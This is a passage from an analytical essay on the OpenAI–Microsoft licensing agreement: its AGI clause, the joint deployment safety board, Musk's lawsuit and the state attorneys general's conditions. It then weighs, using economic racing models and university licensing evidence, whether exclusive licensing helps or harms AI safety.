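Third, Microsoft accepted compute thresholds that applied if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone had declared it. These presumably capped the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model. OpenAI described the thresholds as significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models, so they did not restrict Microsoft when it signed. A fixed limit also weakens as training methods improve, because the same compute produces a better model. The limits applied only until a declaration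 of AGI, which suggests they were meant to stop Microsoft from overtaking OpenAI with OpenAI's own methods, not to contain a dangerous system.

In February 2026, a joint statement published by OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. Two months later, the companies amended the agreement. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in force, and The Next Web reported that the amendment had removed it entirely.

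The announcement, which OpenAI and Microsoft published in identical wording, supports a slightly narrower conclusion. It never mentions AGI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so reaching AGI no longer ends them. Microsoft's licence to models and products runs to a fixed date and is no longer exclusive, so no exclusivity remains for AGI to end.

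Research IP may be the exception. The October terms end Microsoft's rights to it early if the panel verifies AGI, and the companies have not announced a change to that provision, so the trigger and the panel may still apply there. The guardrails and compute thresholds may also remain in force.

The April amendment mattered less to OpenAI's mission than the October agreement, in which OpenAI had already given up the power to withhold AGI from Microsoft. Under the terms in force before the amendment, reaching AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity and its share of OpenAI's revenue, but not its right to use the most powerful models. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against OpenAI's plans, regretted the loss of that power in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) because the charity had once promised to govern AGI itself.

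### The joint safety board

Microsoft (2023) told the British government that it and OpenAI had also established the process for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. When a model passed agreed capability thresholds, staff documented its risks, and the board reviewed the documents before the model's first release. Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models that had gone through this process.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, publicly alleged in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval. The allegation appeared in a *New York Times* report reprinted by NZ Herald (2024). Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that Microsoft at first denied it but later confirmed the test to the *Times*. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* cites a 2026 *New Yorker*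 investigation in reporting that OpenAI had advised against the test.

OpenAI's directors did not learn of the test from Altman, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book about the company. He had also told them that the joint board had approved three controversial changes to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. The directors could not enforce a rule without knowing that Microsoft had broken it.

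OpenAI's managers knew, but they could not stop Microsoft from using its own copy of the model, and OpenAI could have lost its computing power in a serious dispute. There is no public sign that Microsoft was penalized.

The board may still have had some effect. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before its public release in March 2023, although it is unclear how much of that delay the board caused. Kokotajlo thought OpenAI's safety procedures rarely slowed anything down. The companies did not mention the board when they announced their new terms in October 2025 and April 2026, so outsiders cannot tell whether it still reviews models.

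### Who can sue

Normally, only the parties to a contract, or someone they meant to give that right, can enforce it. A Bing user in India could not sue Microsoft for ignoring the joint board, even though the board existed partly to protect users. The state attorney general can act for the people a charity must benefit. In OpenAI's case, the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies those people as "all of humanity".

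A donor can sometimes also sue. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, claimed that his money had created a charitable trust and that Altman and Brockman had breached it to enrich themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

At the trial in Oakland, California, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, testified that the charity had given up significant value in both Microsoft's 2023 investment and the 2025 restructuring without properly assessing what it got in return (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). His opinion assumed that Musk's lawyers could prove their account of the facts. OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that the charity's stake was worth an estimated $200 billion and asked which part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer answered that the charity could have had more money.

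On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late (Fortune, 2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims, so the court never ruled on their merits. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that the jury did not decide whether Microsoft had helped to breach the trust. Musk said he would appeal.

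The time limit was three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. Musk filed the federal case in August 2024, so the finding implies he knew enough to sue before August 2021, about two years after Microsoft's first investment. A donor who waits to see whether a deal harms the mission can therefore lose the right to challenge it.

### OpenAI's commitments to two states

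The attorneys general of Delaware and California got further by acting before the deal was done. OpenAI needed them not to object to its restructuring, and in October 2025 it accepted conditions in return. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the fullest version:

- The charity alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
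- The charity's safety committee can stop the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk rules would allow.
- The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board.
- The charity must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain changes, such as a change of control or a change to the company's mission.

The charity can also use the company's research, models and staff without paying, as far as it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the charity's board decides. This right resembles the research right that a university reserves in an exclusive licence, but it does not extend to other institutions, and the arrangements must preserve the value of OpenAI's intellectual property. Outside safety researchers therefore get access only if the charity gives it to them.

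The state can take disputes over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, so the promises are easier to enforce than a public pledge. Not For Private Gain considered the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original plan, which would have left the charity with no control over the company. But the group pointed out that nearly all of the charity's directors also sat on the company's board. Other shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though they can remove no more than a third of the directors in a year. The charity's directors have a reason to favour speed, because the charity will receive extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

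Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen was more sceptical. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. There is no public sign so far that the safety committee has stopped a release, which could mean that it had no need to or that it is unwilling to.

Microsoft is not a party to the memorandum. The committee has authority over OpenAI and the companies OpenAI controls, and Microsoft is not one of them. The India test exposed a gap in the published terms, which do not show whether Microsoft would also have to hold back a model that the committee blocked if Microsoft already had a copy.

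### Why some terms lasted

The university terms that worked best had a clear test and a remedy that the licensor could use alone. The Broad can tell whether a product is a gene drive, and a scientist with a reserved right does not need the licensee's cooperation to run an experiment. But OpenAI and Microsoft could argue about whether OpenAI had reached AGI or whether guardrails were appropriate, and their joint board depended on Microsoft to submit its plans for review.

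Bargaining power also mattered. OpenAI could have lost its only source of computing by confronting Microsoft in 2022, whereas a university that cancels one licence loses some income. OpenAI had more suppliers by October 2025, but it still wanted Microsoft's support for the restructuring. A university that depends on one sponsor, as Scripps would have depended on Sandoz, may be a better comparison.

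A term that costs the licensee a lot also gives both sides a reason to agree to drop it. Suppose the AGI clause cost Microsoft 30 in expected profits and was worth 10 to OpenAI and 40 to the public. If Microsoft offered OpenAI something worth 20 to drop the clause, both companies would gain 10 and the public would lose 40. The Broad's ban on sterile seeds cost Monsanto so little that it had no reason to pay for the ban's removal. The survival of terms that cost licensees little is therefore weak evidence that more expensive terms would survive.

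An outsider whose consent the parties need can block such a trade. NIH got Scripps and Sandoz to rewrite their contract because it could threaten Scripps's rights to federally funded inventions. But an outsider does not always protect the most important term. While the attorneys general were reviewing OpenAI's restructuring, OpenAI gave Microsoft rights to models built after AGI, and they did not stop it. Instead, they secured the safety committee's power to halt releases, in an agreement that OpenAI cannot end without California's written consent.

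## Arguments that exclusivity harms or helps safety

Contract terms can limit the damage an exclusive licence does to a mission, but exclusivity may not be bad for AI safety. There are plausible arguments that it harms safety and that it helps.

### The argument that exclusivity harms safety

1. Outside researchers need a frontier model to study its safety, so the model is a research tool.
2. Exclusive rights over research tools reduce outside research.
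3. A licensee values safety findings less than the public does.
4. A laboratory that depends on its licensee for compute cannot hold out against the licensee's demands.

If all four premises are true, an exclusive licence reduces safety research by outsiders, and neither the licensee nor the laboratory will make up the loss.

Whether researchers need the model depends on what they are studying. Academics could study emergent misalignment in open models. But they need to use a product to find out whether it gives dangerous advice, and they usually need its weights to find out why. They also can't use a weaker model to study a problem that appears only in the most capable ones. The premise that researchers need the model therefore holds for testing a product for faults and is weaker for work on general methods.

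Good evidence shows that exclusive rights over research tools reduce outside research. Scientists turned away from DuPont's mice, Celera's genes and the research tools that the University of California licensed. DuPont also demanded oversight of what scientists published, according to an account that Mowery and colleagues quote. But biologists would otherwise have shared those mice freely, whereas OpenAI chose to withhold GPT-3's weights before it licensed the model. This evidence is therefore relevant to AI only where the laboratory would have shared more without the exclusive deal. The clearest possible example is OpenAI's open-weight models, which its earlier contract with Microsoft seems to have restricted.

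Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, explain in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* why a company gains less from safety than the public does. Buyers can't easily judge how safe an AI system is, so they won't pay much more for a safer one. Many of the harms fall on people who never bought the system. A company also can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth 100 could spend 5 to cut the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%, and the disaster would cost the public 10,000. Spending the 5 would save the public 100 on average but the company only 1, so the company doesn't spend it.

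This reasoning applies equally to a laboratory with no licensee or a company that shares its licence, so although its premise is true, it doesn't show that exclusivity makes things worse. Exclusivity adds only a sole licensee's stronger reason to prevent a damaging test.

Microsoft's apparently unpunished test of GPT-4 in India supports the premise about dependence, as does the record of biotechnology firms that were short of money. But Microsoft's power came from supplying OpenAI's compute, and a non-exclusive licensee that supplied all of it would have been just as hard to refuse. A laboratory desperate for compute is also more likely to agree to exclusivity, so it is easy to mistake an effect of dependence for an effect of the exclusive licence.

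OpenAI is less dependent now. Amazon has completed its $50 billion investment and holds roughly 5% of the company, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cites the *Financial Times*.

### The argument that exclusivity helps safety

1. Exclusive profits can pay for safety work.
2. Fewer firms deploying the same model means less racing.
3. Secrecy slows the spread of dangerous methods.
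4. One accountable deployer is easier to supervise.

A company will pay more for an exclusive licence, and the laboratory could spend the extra money on safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner. When only a few companies compete, extra resources can also make AGI safer, because the companies put some of them into safety. Above a certain number of companies, extra resources make AGI less safe.

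Past that point, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that this happens because a company that drops out would still suffer any catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. Nobody knows whether the AI industry has passed that point. OpenAI's record is not encouraging, since its Superalignment team was short of compute while Microsoft's licence was exclusive.

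Selling access to more companies might also increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one laboratory that sells access to its model to several competing companies. These companies bear the cost of accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice. The laboratory and the companies can each pay for extra safety training. The laboratory's training benefits every company, so the laboratory earns more from it when more companies buy access.

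Suppose the training costs the laboratory 10 and is worth 3 to each deployer, and the laboratory can bargain for half of that value. With four deployers, it would collect 6, so it doesn't do the training, even though the training is worth 12 to them in total. With seven, it would collect 10.5, so it does the training.

In Tsoy's model, adding deployers can reduce total safety spending. When there are few deployers, the total depends on what they spend, and each new rival reduces the sales that make this spending worthwhile. Total spending therefore falls at first and rises only once there are enough deployers that it depends on the laboratory's spending instead. OpenAI and Microsoft were already both selling products built on the same models, so ending exclusivity raised the number of deployers from two to about four, which could be on either side of the turning point. The model also leaves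 out catastrophic risks, the main concern in the racing literature.

### Whether fewer deployers means less racing

The claim that fewer competitors take more care comes from mathematical models of races to build powerful AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known one. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

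The teams also feel some enmity, from 0 if they don't mind a rival winning to 1 if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how skilled any of them is, each chooses a safety level equal to the maximum skill divided by the product of the enmity and the number of teams, up to a limit of 1. If the maximum skill is 1 and the enmity is 0.5, two teams choose 1 ÷ (0.5 × 2) = 1, so there is no disaster. Five teams choose 1 ÷ (0.5 × 5) = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. A team with four rivals will probably lose anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting corners on safety.

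Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gets a similar result from a more detailed model of the "takeoff" from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. In the model, a catastrophe at one laboratory ruins them all, but each laboratory considers only its own share of the danger it adds, and arriving early improves its chance of leading the market.

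| Laboratories | Compute spent on making models more capable | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% is an assumption Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the table is useful for comparing cases, not for estimating the actual risk. If the assumed chance for three racing laboratories is 25%, a common rule still cuts it to about 4%. Gan also finds that if just one of the three slowed to the pace in the last row, the others would slow only a little, and the industry would get about 27% of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring. Even if the end of exclusivity let OpenAI refuse a licensee's demands for speed, the benefit would depend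 largely on its rivals.

These models support the claim that fewer AI developers would be safer, but the premise is about companies that deploy the same AI model. Microsoft's licence did not remove any developer from the race, and it may have increased competition. Amazon couldn't sell OpenAI's models, which gave it a reason to back Anthropic, though it probably had other reasons.

Exclusivity can also leave some companies behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people losing a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development. A company that can license the leading model has less need to catch up by developing unsafely. The experiment studied people playing a game, so it is only suggestive evidence about companies.

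The best argument for exclusivity in the racing models is that it might fund a lead. In Armstrong's model, when teams know each other's skill, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity. With enmity at 0.5, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the safety level from 0.4 to 0.8. A laboratory that used an exclusive deal to get further ahead could therefore take more care.

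Askell and her co-authors question whether competition must lead to a race. They point out that the argument for a race depends on an advantage for the first company to enter a market, while later entrants often do better. They think drug companies don't race each other to the bottom on safety because regulation and lawsuits make unsafe products expensive.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that two profit-seeking firms can restrain each other without government intervention. In their model, safety research advances at a steady speed, and both firms face a risk of disaster whenever the leader's AI is ahead of that research. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, the leader eventually pauses until safety research or the other firm catches up. At intermediate levels, either outcome can last.

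### Secrecy and supervision

Secrecy can mean hiding how capable a laboratory's AI is or hiding the methods behind it. The racing models give different answers about each.

Armstrong and his co-authors found that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. With two teams, a maximum skill of 2 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either team's skill, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if both teams know both. But they warn that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements.

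Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Firms in their model can respond to each other over time, whereas teams in Armstrong's model choose a safety level once. Real laboratories can respond to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide.

Gan's model, which concerns methods, also favours openness. In the model, if every laboratory immediately published its findings about capabilities, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. Actual publication falls well short of this because laboratories publish late and withhold some research. Foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

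None of these models includes the risk that criminals will use published methods to do harm, which is the best reason to keep some methods secret. However, a laboratory can keep a method secret without licensing it, and licensing it means sharing it with another company. An exclusive licence therefore protects secrecy better than several licences would, but less well than granting no licence.

Supervision has a similar problem, because a sole deployer is easier to watch but harder to punish. OpenAI had only Microsoft to watch, but could not easily punish it for the India test. A laboratory that earns 100 through a sole deployer loses all of it by cutting that deployer off. If the same revenue came through four equal deployers, cutting off one would lose the laboratory at most 25, and some of that deployer's customers would move to the other three.

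Governments would find one deployer easier to inspect than several, but they do not currently inspect deployers. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Microsoft did not sign, although it has rights to OpenAI's models and builds its own. The accord sets no penalties and, as Gan points out, does not limit how fast the laboratories develop AI.

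### How far the university evidence applies

Most of the evidence that exclusive control reduces research comes from biology. AI licensing differs in some ways that could strengthen this effect and others that could weaken it.

If a training method is kept as a trade secret, safety researchers who don't know about it can't criticise it. The university evidence mostly concerns published inventions, so it understates the harm exclusivity can do when methods are secret.

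The evidence also understates how much the breadth of AI deals matters. Scientists who disliked DuPont's terms could often use another mouse, and a university that regrets a licence can offer its next invention on better terms. Microsoft's rights cover the models and products that OpenAI makes through 2032, so outsiders can't wait for one that the deal doesn't cover. The original contract between Scripps and Sandoz is a closer comparison, but it never took effect, so it provides no evidence of how such a deal affects research.

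The university evidence overstates the risk of exclusivity when the licensor keeps developing the technology itself. A university usually leaves development to its licensee, which may shelve the invention. OpenAI kept developing, selling and testing its models throughout Microsoft's exclusive licence, so Microsoft could not have shelved them. The two companies also compete for customers, which gives each some reason to look for faults in the other's products.

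Laboratories with no exclusive licensee also keep secrets, as Google DeepMind's publication rules and Anthropic's redactions show, so the university evidence overstates the effect of an exclusive licence. Suppose outsiders would publish 100 studies of a model if they had full access, and an exclusive licence reduces whatever research would otherwise happen by a quarter. The licence prevents 25 studies if the laboratory would otherwise have given full access, but only 10 if the laboratory's own secrecy had already cut the number to 40.

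The university studies probably understate how much outside research is lost when a laboratory keeps its models and methods secret, and overstate how much of that loss an exclusive licence causes.

### After April 2026

Microsoft's licence stopped being exclusive on 27 April 2026, so both arguments can be tested. If exclusivity harmed safety, outsiders should gradually get better access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI should find it easier to refuse a partner's demands. If it helped, OpenAI should have less money for safety, its deployers should hurry more, and dangerous abilities should spread further.

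| What might change | If exclusivity was harmful | If exclusivity was helpful | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside research on OpenAI's models | More, with deeper access | Little change | More places to buy access, but no sign of deeper access |
| OpenAI's spending on safety | Steady or higher | Lower | No public figures that would show a change |
| Speed of release | Slower when OpenAI has doubts | Faster, as deployers compete | Hard to separate from the wider race |
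| Control over deployers | Stronger, because OpenAI can drop one | Weaker, because there are more to watch | No public dispute that would test it |

The number of deployers has grown. OpenAI's models reached Google's cloud in October, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026). OpenAI (2026) announced on 1 December that its models had grown faster than any other provider's on Amazon's Bedrock service in less than six months. In the same announcement, it offered eligible Amazon customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work.

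This gives some support to the argument that exclusivity helps safety, because a model that can find security flaws for defenders may also find them for attackers, and one more company now distributes it. But OpenAI limits who can use the model. The additional clouds sell most safety researchers the same kind of access they already had, which does not include the weights.

Microsoft has meanwhile become more of a rival. Stan (2026) reported in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* that in July the company began using its own models in place of OpenAI's and Anthropic's for some features of its apps. Ali Farhadi, who leads its Superintelligence team, told Foley (2026) in *Microsoft 2.5* that self-sufficiency was a long-term mission. In November the company announced seven new models (Microsoft AI, 2026, *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance*).

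In the racing models, another developer at the frontier adds risk, so Microsoft's new freedom to compete looks like a point in favour of exclusivity. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) links that freedom to the rewritten agreement. However, the October 2025 agreement had already let Microsoft pursue AGI on its own while its licence was still exclusive. Microsoft's models would also have to match the best ones before they added much to the race.

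Seven months is too short to see an effect on research, since researchers took years to respond fully when DuPont relaxed its terms. The change in April also ended only part of the exclusivity if Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods are still exclusive.

Researchers could send the same dangerous requests to the same OpenAI model through Microsoft, Amazon, Google and OpenAI itself, and compare how often each version refuses. They would probably need the companies' permission. Large differences would show that the choice of deployer matters for safety.

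Another chance to test whether the licence encourages secrecy will come when Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's methods expire, no later than the end of 2030. If OpenAI then publishes many more of its methods, the licence was probably part of the reason it had kept them secret. If nothing changes, competition is the more likely explanation.
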